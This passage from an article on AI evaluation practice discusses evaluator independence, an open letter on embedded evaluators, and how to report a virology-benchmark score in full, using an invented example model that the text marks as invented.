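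These ties don't show that any particular finding is wrong. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is the most serious for reporting. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not get to test the next model, and a ban on deleting findings doesn't help if the evaluator has already softened them.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), signed by more than 100 people, concerns outside evaluators who work within AI companies. It asks companies to use several evaluation organisations and to let them say how their conclusions differ, which would make it harder to drop one critic quietly. It also says evaluators should keep full editorial control and have no other significant commercial business with the companies. That last condition could matter for SecureBio, which licenses tests to several leading developers as well as assessing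 their models.

### Rewriting a one-line claim

If a company reports only that "the model beat experts on VCT", readers can't tell which version of the test or the model the company used, whether the model beat the average expert or all of them, or whether safeguards affected the score. Below is an example of a better statement. The model, its results, the threshold set in advance and the outside review are invented, but the size of the test and the details about the virologists are real.

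> Model M scored 48% on the original Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an average of 22% for virologists. The company used all 322 questions in the select-all format, where one wrong choice gives no marks, and averaged ten runs. The 95% range is 43% to 53%, if the questions are treated as a sample of similar ones. The company tested the version it later released, with the external filters off but the model's trained refusals active. The model used the highest reasoning setting and had no web search. It refused 4% of the questions, which count as wrong here. Leaving them out gives 50%. Each virologist answered only questions in their own specialities, with internet access and 15 to 30 minutes per question. Before the test, the company told an outside institute that a score below 22% would be evidence against expert-level troubleshooting. The result therefore does not rule out that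 ability. It also does not show that a beginner could do laboratory work with the model's help. The company has withheld the questions, its full prompts and the scores for each topic. The institute examined all three and found nothing that would change the conclusion.

This short statement would not get full marks under STREAM. The company would have to add the number of virologists, their qualifications and how SecureBio recruited them. It would also have to include a sample question, with SecureBio's permission, and the remaining details about interpretation, such as how long its staff had to consider the results.

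Including the wording that led to the fewest refusals would make the statement worse, because it could help someone misuse the model and readers don't need it to understand the score. Whether to include the scores for each topic is harder to decide. They could show a wrongdoer where the model is most useful, but a biosecurity specialist would want to know whether the model did well on the most worrying techniques or mainly on routine ones. The institute could say which in general terms, without naming the techniques.
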